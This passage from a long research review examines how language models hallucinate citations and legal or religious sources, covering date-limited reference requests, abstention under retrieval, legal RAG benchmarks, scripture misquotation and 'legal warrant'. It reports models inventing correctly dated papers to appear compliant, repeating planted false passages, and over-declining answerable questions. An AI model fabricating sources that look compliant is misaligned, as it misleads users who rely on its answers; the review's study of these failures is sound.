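| Five references, with no claim to have memorised training documents | 34.9% | 16.5% | 48.7% |
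| All three demands together, eight references | 10.6% | 35.9% | 53.6% |

The limit on years cut the share of verified references by more than two thirds, yet only 1.5% of the references fell outside the permitted years. The share of real papers was probably a little higher than the verified share, with or without the limit, since 4 of the 35 unresolved references that the researchers checked by hand turned out to exist. If that sample is typical, the limit reduced the share of real papers from about 43% to 18%.

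A model can meet a date limit with invented papers, because the year is just another part of the citation format that it can fill in. A user who asks for five papers published since 2021 and gets five complete citations dated 2021 or later has good reason to think the model followed the instruction, and software that checks the format would accept the list. The same could happen to a lawyer who asks for Second Circuit decisions from the last three years and gets a list with the right court and a recent year in every entry.

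Compliance is harder to verify for instructions about truth than for instructions about form. A reader can see at once whether a reference falls in the right date range. But invented references look like real ones, so a reader who wants to know whether a model followed "Cite only papers you are confident exist" has to look up each one, and the instruction saves no work.

Some of the harm from the date limit may have come from how recent the dates were. Every range ended in 2025 and half covered five years or less, so the prompt steered the models towards recent papers, which they had learned least about. A limit to the 1990s might have done much less harm. Naser's audit, which set no fixed range, found a similar weakness on recent work.

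Claude's share of verified references rose under the survey prompt, which required eight references, perhaps because a broad survey let it cite well-known papers. The share for Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller open model, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Asking for more references seems to do harm only when a model hasn't learned enough papers to supply them.

None of the five prompts let the models give fewer references, and the models nearly always supplied about the number requested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm that demands can do than of whether a warning might help. All the models in this study and in FiqhQA are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but judging an instruction by its visible effects is likely to remain a problem.

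### An experiment that would settle the question

The two studies by Kalai and Moon come closest to a proper test, but neither covers law, religion or citations. A better test would give current models questions that have a known answer and a known source, such as the case that established a rule or the verse behind a ruling. It would also include some questions that have no valid source. Each model would answer every question with an order to guess, with no instruction, with a plain warning, and with an explicit option to decline. The researchers would report how many answers were right, wrong or declined in each condition, and would score the source separately from the answer. They would need several wordings of each instruction and far more than 48 questions. With 48 questions, an error rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, while 1,000 questions would reduce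 it to about 3.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in the baseline run, where it has to guess when unsure, and declines 30 when given a warning. If it picked those 30 at random, it would get about 42 right and 28 wrong, and the warning would only have made refusals more common. If it got 55 right and 15 wrong, it would have declined mostly questions it would otherwise have got wrong. If it got 65 right and 5 wrong, the warning would also have made some of its answers more accurate, because it would have got more questions right than before while answering fewer.

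## What happens when the retrieved sources do not contain the answer?

When a model has passages to work from, a developer can give it a more specific instruction, such as "Answer only from the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, say so." Casetext's promise that CoCounsel would answer from reliable databases or not at all depends on combining retrieval with an instruction like this. The instruction is most useful when the search has missed the answer, but that is also when it is hardest to follow.

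Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and the search finds only a rule that the landlord must send a list of deductions within 14 days. The model can abstain and report that the passages give no deadline for returning the deposit. It can answer "30 days" from memory, which may be the law somewhere else. Or it can misapply the 14-day rule and answer "14 days" with a link to a real statute, which would be a misgrounded claim.

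### Relevant passages that don't answer the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient. A sufficient passage doesn't have to be true, so software can apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

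Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, and its labels matched the human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then tested five models, all now long out of date, on the same 115 questions. Human labelers had judged the passages sufficient for 63 of the questions and insufficient for the other 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
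| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

So the models usually declined when the passages fell short, but they still gave a wrong answer 15% to 40% of the time.

Passages may also make a model less likely to decline to answer. On larger question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions with no passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is expected, since the passages gave the models answers to some questions. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of all questions wrongly with no passages, and 66.1% wrongly when the passages were insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient passages,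 which were probably harder, so the two are not directly comparable. For the small Mistral model, wrong answers on one set of multi-step questions fell slightly with passages, from 63.6% to 59.4%.

Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would discard good answers. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes because a passage supplied one missing link. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to refuse, which raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10%. They also trained Mistral on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but it then declined fewer questions than before.

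### Telling the model to use only the passages

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested instructions and retrieval together. Three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered 1,000 general knowledge questions, each accompanied by five passages. One prompt told the models to answer using only the passages. A stricter prompt also told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

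When all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the small models given the stricter prompt answered at most 1% of the time. Without that prompt's added rule, they answered under 4% of the time in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The output format probably helped, because every response had to include a field marked either "answer" or "abstain". An explicit option to decline also had a large effect in Moon's experiments.

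When the passages did contain the answer, the added rule reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. It removed about seven wrong answers and six right ones per 100 questions.

Setiawan also made misleading passages by replacing the right answer with a false one. In a passage identifying the singer of a song, for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The models should have abstained, but under the stricter prompt they answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those responses repeated the false answer.

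Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, but a model that repeats the planted name has followed the prompt. The passage is relevant, and by Joren's definition it is sufficient. An instruction to rely on the passages can't protect a reader from a mistake in them. The legal equivalent is a collection that contains an overruled decision not marked as overruled.

One method compared the model's answer with what it would have said from memory and abstained when the two conflicted. This reduced the share of questions answered from misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share answered from good passages to 33.4%, which few users would accept.

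### Searching again can make abstention less likely

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer models on questions about the video game Minecraft. Minecraft is useful for this test because the game keeps changing and a public wiki records each addition. The searchable collection contained the wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. It included the answers to 700 questions, while the answers to another 300 appeared only on pages created later. Lawyers face the same problem when they ask about a statute passed after their database was last updated.

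One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the collection covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without passages, made up a figure of 8. Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as correct. They call the second "premise denial", since the model had no good grounds for ruling the item out.

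The models could use both the passages and their memory. These are the averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting:

| Condition | Correctly admitted not knowing | Accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval therefore made these models much more likely to abstain on the 300 questions, none of which had an answer in the collection. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval reduced abstention, but their result covers all questions, including many that retrieval made answerable.

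The bottom row shows that the extra searches in agentic retrieval added less than a point of accuracy and reduced correct abstention by ten points, although agentic retrieval did well in the Qur'an experiment by Bhatia and colleagues. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After searching further, it answered with facts about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Each new search can return another passage that the model mistakes for an answer. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, likewise found that irrelevant material in longer contexts made answers worse.

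Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Repeated searching makes sense when the answer is spread over several databases, but if no database has it, the system also needs a reliable way to stop and report that. In their prompt for repeated searches, Thakur and colleagues asked the model whether it had enough to answer, but not whether it should answer at all, so a better prompt might reduce the damage.

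Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it correctly declined to answer. As usual, stricter prompting and training also made models decline questions they could have answered. They declined many of these when a prompt from another benchmark limited them to the passages. Special training in abstention raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

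### Eight systems on European data protection and Luxembourg civil law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is the most detailed recent test in law. It paired four models with two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares embeddings to find passages with similar meaning. Each system answered 149 English questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, which the same researchers introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert reviewed them.

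Software split each answer into claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any of the ten retrieved passages supported it. The table gives the average share of hallucinated claims per answer and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Search and model | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
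| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5, GPT-4o | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate of hallucinated claims on the GDPR, at 1.5%, but its answers averaged 17.9 claims each, so 30 of the 149 answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Half of those 30 had exactly one, and the worst had five. Mixtral with E5 had three times the rate of hallucinated claims, but it made only six claims per answer, so the share of answers affected was almost the same. A lawyer could reasonably prefer the shorter answers, which take less time to check.

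The 1.5% also leaves out some kinds of error. If GPT-5 applied a real GDPR rule to the wrong situation, the claim would still pass because a passage supported it. About 49% of its claims had support in a passage but did not appear in the reference answer. Das and colleagues classify these as incorrect, which is probably too harsh, since a long answer will include true details that a short reference answer omits. The real error rate is presumably between these two figures and much closer to 1.5%.

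The software's labels are also rough. Among 453 claims about the GDPR that the legal expert labelled, the software recognised 73% of the supported claims, 72% of those the text neither supported nor contradicted, and only one of the seven contradicted claims. Das and colleagues also report separate rates for contradicted claims, but the software missed too many contradictions for those rates to be reliable.

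BM25 should return the same passages whichever model reads them, but in the French results the retrieved passages covered about 91% of the reference answers' claims for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and about 65% for Llama and Mixtral. The researchers don't explain the difference. The two open models may have received worse passages, in which case the table exaggerates how much worse the models themselves are.

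### Why word matching suited GPT-5

On the GDPR questions, the passages that BM25, a word-matching method, found for GPT-5 covered 86.1% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65.4% for E5, a semantic search model. Das and colleagues suggest that semantic search finds passages that are related to the question but don't necessarily govern it, while word matching suits the fixed vocabulary of law. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) likewise argues, in general terms, that legal correctness "is not a matter of semantic similarity".

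When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, GPT-5 filled the gaps from memory. With E5, about 14% of its claims had no support in the passages. The reference answers confirmed some of these (8.6% of all claims) but not the rest (5.6%). With BM25, the figures were 1.6% and 1.5%. The prompt asked for an answer "based on the context", without the word "only" or an option to decline. These figures suggest roughly what a stricter prompt would have done. If GPT-5 had obeyed an instruction to use only the passages, with E5 it would have dropped about three correct claims for every two that were wrong or unconfirmed. With BM25, the better search, it would have dropped far fewer claims of either kind.

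That prompt came from *RAGChecker* (2024), a set of tools for diagnosing retrieval systems, which also tested a stricter version outside law. The stricter prompt told models to be faithful to the documents, use as much relevant information as possible and watch for errors in the text. The share of claims supported by the passages rose from 92.2% to 93.6%, but the share of claims that came from a passage but didn't match the reference answer also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

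The advantage of word matching may come partly from how the benchmark was made. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the legal texts, so they probably share more words with those texts than a client's question would. Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems, excluding Mixtral, on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law. This time, GPT-5 did better with semantic search. On the GDPR, 18.3% of its answers contained a hallucinated claim with semantic search (E5), compared with 22.5% with word matching (BM25). On the civil code, the figures were 25.4% and 33.8%. GPT-4o and Llama also did better with semantic search on both laws.

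The researchers conclude that these questions confirm the main trends of the benchmark. Llama was again generally the weakest model, but GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the benchmark, did worse than both GPT-4o systems on each law. With 71 questions per law, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The differences are still a good reason not to choose a search method from the benchmark alone.

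### Questions that assume a rule that doesn't exist

One benchmark question is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. The search makes this error easy because the regulation has many passages on assessments, safeguards and transparency, which a model can combine into a duty that none of them contains.

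GPT-5 with BM25 had no hallucinated claims on the benchmark's false-premise questions, but there were only 13 of them, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. The expert's set had 26 on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. The same system hallucinated in about 32% of its answers there. Across both search methods, GPT-5 had at least one hallucinated claim in 36 of 114 answers to false-premise questions, compared with 22 of 116 answers to general research questions. GPT-4o showed no clear difference between the two types on the civil code.

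These counts don't measure how often a model accepted the premise, because a model could reject the registry and still add an unsupported detail about something else.

A developer could add an instruction such as "Before answering, check whether the question assumes a rule that the passages do not support." If this instruction closed the gap between GPT-5's results on the two types of question, GPT-5's rate on false premises would fall from about 32% to 19%, a worthwhile gain for one sentence. Das and colleagues call for better checking of premises but did not vary the prompt, so their study doesn't show whether the instruction would work.

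Evidence from outside law is mixed. The one-line warning that Omar and colleagues tested cut errors over invented medical terms by a third, without any retrieval. Setiawan had models reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient, but this only reduced how often they answered when given misleading passages from 41.6% to 37.8%. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) added a separate step that checked the question's premise against retrieved evidence before the model answered. On questions that required linking several facts, detection of false premises rose from 68.7% without retrieval to 79.3% with it, and to 95.2% with a more specialised search. This suggests that the quality of the evidence matters at least as much as telling the model to look for it.

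An instruction to check premises could also cause errors like Qwen3's reply about copper horse armor. Ten passages that don't mention a registry are weak evidence that the law doesn't require one. Searching the full text of the GDPR would give much stronger evidence, but a database of court decisions is never complete in this way. Telling the model to answer only from the passages doesn't solve the problem either, because laws rarely list the duties they don't impose, so the model will seldom find a passage that contradicts the premise. A better prompt would ask the model to name the assumption, say what it searched, and report that it found no support. That answer would be accurate whether the rule didn't exist or the search had missed it.

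## Is a fixed scripture easier to protect than a changing body of law?

The Qur'an's fixed wording makes misquotations easier to catch than they are in law. A database can hold the whole text, and nobody amends its verses, while courts issue new rulings every day and overturn some old ones. The fixed wording helps far less with doctrine, because a model can quote a verse perfectly and still misstate what the religion teaches.

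### What an exact match proves

An exact match shows that a string of words occurs in a stored text. How useful that is depends on the kind of text.

| Text | What a match proves | What it leaves open | What else the record needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qur'an, in Arabic | The words are in the Qur'an | Whether the verse answers the question, and how jurists read it | Chapter and verse |
| Hadith | A collection contains the report | Whether scholars accept it as authentic | Collection, number and grade |
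| Bible | Some translation has these words | Whether it is the translation the answer names | Translation and edition |
| Statute | The words were law at some time | Whether they were in force on the date that matters | Place, and start and end dates |
| Court decision | A judge wrote the words | Whether they belong to the ruling, bind this court and are still good law | Court, date, author and later treatment |

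Even the Qur'an has several accepted readings. In its opening chapter, the most widespread reading calls God *mālik* (master) of the Day of Judgment, while the Warsh reading, common in North and West Africa, has *malik* (king). A checker that stores only one of these would reject the other, but storing both prevents this.

Hadith are harder to protect than Quran verses. They fill many collections, the numbering can differ between editions, and the models in IslamicEval quoted them less accurately. Scholars grade each report as sound, good, weak or fabricated, largely by examining the people who passed it on. Ibn al-Jawzi, a twelfth-century scholar in Baghdad, compiled a book of reports he judged fabricated, including the popular "Seek knowledge, even in China". A checker that searched a large hadith library for matching text would find this report in his book and approve it. The database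 therefore has to store each report's grade as well as its text, and it should name the scholar who gave the grade, since scholars disagree.

Most Bible readers use a translation. The King James Version of Psalm 23 has "I shall not want", and the New International Version has "I lack nothing". Both are genuine, but a chatbot that credits the second to the King James Version has misquoted it. The Bible's contents vary too. A citation to the Book of Tobit is valid in a Catholic Bible, but most Protestant Bibles don't include the book.

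Loose matching can't make up for a missing translation. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of machine translations of Buddhist texts from Pali, gives three human translations of a verse about a crow that pecks at a stone and leaves disappointed. If a chatbot quoted Sujato's version and the checker held only one of the other two, the checker would reject a genuine translation. On the word-matching measure that Omayrah and colleagues used for the Qur'an, Sujato's 20 words score 0.75 against Bodhi's version and 0.45 against Thanissaro's, both below their cut-off of 0.85. To accept Sujato's version in either case, the cut-off could be no higher than 0.45. GPT-5.5's translation, in which "the crow's offspring" flies away, scores 0.43 against either version, and the audit marked it as a major error. The checker therefore needs to store each translation, and the chatbot needs to name the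 one it is quoting. The same applies to English translations of the Qur'an.

### How often models misquote the Bible

The most widely reported figure comes from Bobby Gruenewald, chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. According to Premier Christian News, he said in an interview that the best model misquotes even the most popular translations at least 15% of the time, and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time. Because of such errors, YouVersion has avoided offering a chatbot that answers theological questions. In November 2026, Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* reported that Gruenewald still saw misquotation as a serious threat to the work of Bible translators.

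This is an executive's estimate, not a published experiment. Australian Prayer Network's *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026) notes that some of the errors may be commas or small changes in wording. Gruenewald considers these important in scripture, but an invented verse is much more serious than a misplaced comma.

An older test had better results. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarises a developer's benchmark in which large models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 405B, did well in all six scenarios. Smaller models often mixed up translations or made up text. Six scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, so the benchmark doesn't refute Gruenewald's figure. A better test would name a translation in each prompt, include obscure verses as well as famous ones, and count wrong words separately from wrong punctuation.

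A lookup like the one Alghifari and colleagues built for the Qur'an should work for any translation the developer can store. Many modern translations are under copyright, so licensing may be as much of an obstacle as the technology.

### Right book, wrong rule

Even when a scripture's wording is fixed, the rule that jurists draw from one verse can depend on others. Qur'an 4:43 tells believers not to pray while drunk, and 5:90 tells them to avoid wine altogether. Jurists generally treat 4:43 as an earlier stage that the full prohibition replaced. If a chatbot quoted 4:43 to show that Muslims may drink between prayers, the quotation would pass an exact-match check even though the doctrine was wrong.

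*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of Islamic legal doctrine. An expert in Islamic law drew the material from 38 books that span 1,200 years and seven schools, including the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shi'i Islam. Nine models, eight from 2025 and one from 2024, answered 718 questions without retrieval. OpenAI's o3 compared their answers with the expert's and marked each as correct, partly correct, incorrect or declined.

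The reported hallucination rates run from 19.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 57.44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 59.21% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The scoring rules count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, even one that only puts a book in the wrong century, as well as partly correct answers that contain something made up. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models invent sources.

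The overall rates also weight all 13 tasks equally, so five questions that compare schools count as much as 267 questions on whether a book covers a topic. If each question counts equally instead, the published percentages imply a rate of about 15% for Claude and 47% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The next table also counts every question once. It shows how often GPT-5, the model with the best overall score, was right when the prompt included worked examples. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much those examples changed the share of right answers across all nine models.

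| What the question asks for | Questions | GPT-5 right | Effect of examples, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A book's author, school or period | 146 | 86% | +1.2 |
| Whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 94% | +10.8 |
| Whether a book mentions another jurist, and which | 83 | 47% | −2.4 |
| A legal maxim or an article of a code | 13 | 62% | −1.7 |
| Exact conditions, distinctions and rules | 112 | 54% | −1.7 |
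| The reason for a rule, or how it applies | 97 | 72% | −1.5 |

GPT-5 was better at explaining rules than at stating them exactly. Elmahjub and colleagues think models can discuss legal principles in general terms without having learned the precise text. That fits the way models learn citations, though graders may also find more reasons to mark a long explanation correct.

One question asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The answer key lists six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left some out and added that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery. The grader counted both additions as hallucinations. But the *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi manual, lists the place of delivery among Abu Hanifa's conditions when the goods are costly to transport, so at least one of the additions may be sound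 doctrine that the answer key omits. Doctrine is much harder to check in this respect than a Qur'an verse, which a grader can compare with a fixed text.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Elmahjub and colleagues ran every question with and without a few solved examples of the same kind of task. They conclude that the examples barely helped, since only two of the nine models improved by more than one point, but their results table shows four. Either count could easily change, because a single question comparing schools moves a model's overall score by 1.5 points. GPT-5 gained 2.2 points overall, but its score would have fallen without two such questions.

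When every question counts equally, the examples raised the share of right answers by 3.5 percentage points. But the whole gain came from questions on whether a book covers a topic. On these, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 79% to 98%, although it could name a book's author only about a fifth of the time. The right answer was probably almost always yes, because the expert had taken the topics from the books, so the examples may just have led the models to answer yes. The prompt also asked for a page number, but a model as weak as Llama 3.1 8B can hardly have known it, so the grader probably didn't require the right one. On all the other questions, the nine models gave 34 fewer right answers out of 4,059 with the examples.

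The examples made one model, Claude, more cautious. With examples, it declined to answer 22 of 83 questions about which other jurists a book mentions, compared with 12 without them. Its flagged hallucinations fell from 28 to 20, and it lost only one right answer. So examples can affect the form of an answer and sometimes whether the model abstains, but they don't supply a rule that the model never learned.

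Elmahjub and colleagues recommend training models on much larger collections of Islamic legal texts. They did not test retrieval, which could supply the same texts without retraining. They also did not compare warnings or other cautionary instructions, so their results provide little evidence about prompting in general.

Fifty-one of the questions contained a false premise. One asked for the "8 conditions" of a *salam* contract, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. When given worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 premises, GPT-5 accepted nine and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. The average acceptance rate was 37.25% without examples and 40.74% with them, a difference of 16 errors in 459 answers, seven of which came from Grok-4. The test mostly measures whether models know the books, because 45 of the premises concerned a book's author, school or period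 and only six misstated a legal condition.

### Vague references

A model can avoid inventing a citation by giving too little detail for anyone to check. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), people in Australia and Britain asked chatbots of their choice everyday questions about Islam. The answers came from six systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Apparent citation hallucinations were "rare", but missing hadith references were "common", as were opinions credited only to "scholars". Answers frequently named a famous collection without giving the hadith's number.

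These labels are not counts, and the analysis covers only the 25 of 50 questions that had complete responses. The "rare" category consists of references that looked authentic but lacked enough detail to trace, so it doesn't measure confirmed inventions. Many of the questions were also easy. A model asked for a hadith about intentions can answer with "Actions are judged by intentions", one of the best-known hadiths. Invention would probably be more common with obscure hadiths.

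Even so, the finding is believable. A developer might respond by instructing the model to give a number and a grade for every hadith. If the model can't supply the right number, that instruction could turn a vague reference into a corrupted one, much as a date limit led models to produce correctly dated papers that nobody could find. Having software copy the number and grade from a database would be safer.

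The chatbots scored about 4.4 out of 5 for Qur'anic interpretation, 3.0 for hadith and 2.1 for Islamic law. This order is consistent with fixed, widely copied texts being easier for models, though the scores rest on the researchers' judgement. The sources also varied when the researchers asked the same question about faith on two phones. One answer drew mainly on recognised Islamic sites and the other partly on social media and forums.

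Retrieval built for Islamic content does not guarantee better references. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had three systems write essays on 50 topics and used o3 with search tools to score them. GPT-4o averaged 3.38 out of 5 for citations. Ansari AI, an assistant that retrieves from the Qur'an and hadith, averaged 3.32, and Fanar, a much smaller model with retrieval, averaged 1.82.

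The near-tie between GPT-4o and Ansari is hard to interpret because their ranking depended on how the researchers asked for the judgement. GPT-4o also scored higher for Islamic accuracy, 3.93 against 3.68. But when an AI judge compared the same essays side by side, it rated Ansari the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics.

### When a real rule does not apply

A real legal citation can mislead in the same way as the wine verse. Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs, asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal, and gets a yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for appeals. But the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who asked on day 40 might give up even though there was still time to appeal.

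Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, use this example to argue that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

- The source exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in the relevant place and to the facts of the case.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for instance, does not appear as the ruling.

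Whether a claim is warranted therefore depends on both the source and the situation. The same 30-day answer with the same citation would be right if the opponent were a private company. Checking the quotation can't distinguish the two cases because the words are identical. A lookup also can't show that a rule is out of date. A chatbot could accurately quote the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and present it as the current constitutional standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

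Refusing to answer isn't always right either. Taranukhin and Shwartz want systems to give the part of the answer that the sources support, and to ask for a missing fact when it would change the rest. If a tenant without heating asks how long they have to file a claim, a chatbot can explain the usual steps but should ask where the tenant lives before giving a deadline.

They also propose weighting errors by the harm they could do. Suppose an answer contains nine correct background statements and one wrong deadline. The ordinary claim-level error rate is 10%. If the deadline has a weight of 10 and each background statement a weight of 1, the weighted rate is 10/19, or 53%. Choosing the weights requires judgement, but the weighted rate better reflects the danger to someone who relies on the answer.

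The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 answers themselves, three for each of six prompts, and did not test any deployed model. All 18 passed the checks for existence and relevance, but by the published labels only seven were adequate. Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the answers to produce such a gap, so the result shows that the labels can separate kinds of failure, but not how often real systems fail. The existence check was also lenient enough to pass the answer that gave the tenant a 30-day deadline, which cited no sources and therefore no fabricated ones.

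One objection is that the law is too contested for consistent labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that evaluators can label a question "unsettled" and reward a model for reporting the disagreement. Another objection is that the method requires too much expert time. They estimate that 250 prompts would take experts 125 to 250 hours, and hard questions could take longer. They also accept that their idea would be less compelling if warrant scores rarely led to a different verdict from existing measures.

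Their argument is right about what a legal answer needs, and Magesh and colleagues had already partly anticipated it by requiring an answer to rest on the governing law. Calling every such failure a hallucination is less helpful, because a missed exception is an error that human lawyers also make, and it calls for a different remedy from an invented case. Their separate labels preserve that distinction, even though they group all these errors under "hallucination".

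Religious sources, like legal ones, have to be checked for jurisdiction, status and date. A Hanafi ruling given to a Shafi'i is like a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, a weak hadith presented as sound has the wrong status, and the verse on praying while drunk is out of date if presented as the complete rule on alcohol. Law can be easier to protect than scripture here because courts have a hierarchy and a later ruling often states that it overrules an earlier one. No court decides between the Hanafi and Shafi'i schools, so a chatbot has to ask which one the user follows or present both.

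### Whether similarity search can handle legal time

Retrieval could give a model grounds for its answer if the search returned the right rule for the relevant date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that searching for similar text cannot ensure this, and uses Brazil's constitution to explain why.

Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights. Amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010 and transport in 2015. If a user asks whether the constitution included a right to housing in 1999, the correct answer is no. But the versions of the article share most of their words, so their embeddings lie close together. The similarity score doesn't account for when each version took effect, so the current version, which mentions housing, may match the question best.

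A different problem arises when a provision depends on text elsewhere in the document. Part of Article 150 lists "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities, but the rule barring governments from taxing the listed groups is in the article's opening lines. A search that returns only the list retrieves genuine legal text but omits the rule that gives it legal effect.

Sometimes the law changes although the text does not. Brazil's constitution has used the same words for the presumption of innocence since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that they allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal. In 2009 it required a final judgment before imprisonment, in 2016 it reversed itself, and in 2019 it returned to the 2009 position. Checking a quotation against the constitution would confirm its wording in any of these years, but would not show which interpretation was in force.

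These examples show that similarity alone is not enough, but not that retrieval must fail, because a search system can store more than embeddings. If each version of Article 6 has a start date and an end date, software can discard every version that was not in force in 1999 before comparing any wording. It can also attach an article's opening lines to each part of the article. Services such as Shepard's already keep comparable records for court decisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends explicit records of this kind, and accepts that a language model can still interpret the question and write the answer.

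The paper doesn't report a benchmark, so it is unclear how often these failures occur in practice. An agentic system that found all the dated versions of Article 6 might well choose the right one. Producing those records is the larger difficulty. A legislature sometimes passes a law that conflicts with an older one without expressly repealing it, and then no official entry shows when the old rule ended. The paper recommends that software flag such cases for a person to interpret, which is sensible but leaves the hardest questions to people.

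### Beyond Islam

Research on other religions has often examined how chatbots present a faith rather than whether they quote it correctly. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* put seven common questions about Christianity, such as "Is the Bible reliable?", to seven platforms and had seven scholars assess the answers. The researchers expected little variation because the systems use similar technology and data. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026), two platforms nudged users toward Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers. DeepSeek gave the most orthodox answers. However, the Gospel Coalition is an evangelical organisation, and a pluralist answer may accurately describe disagreement between religions. Seven questions are also a very small sample.

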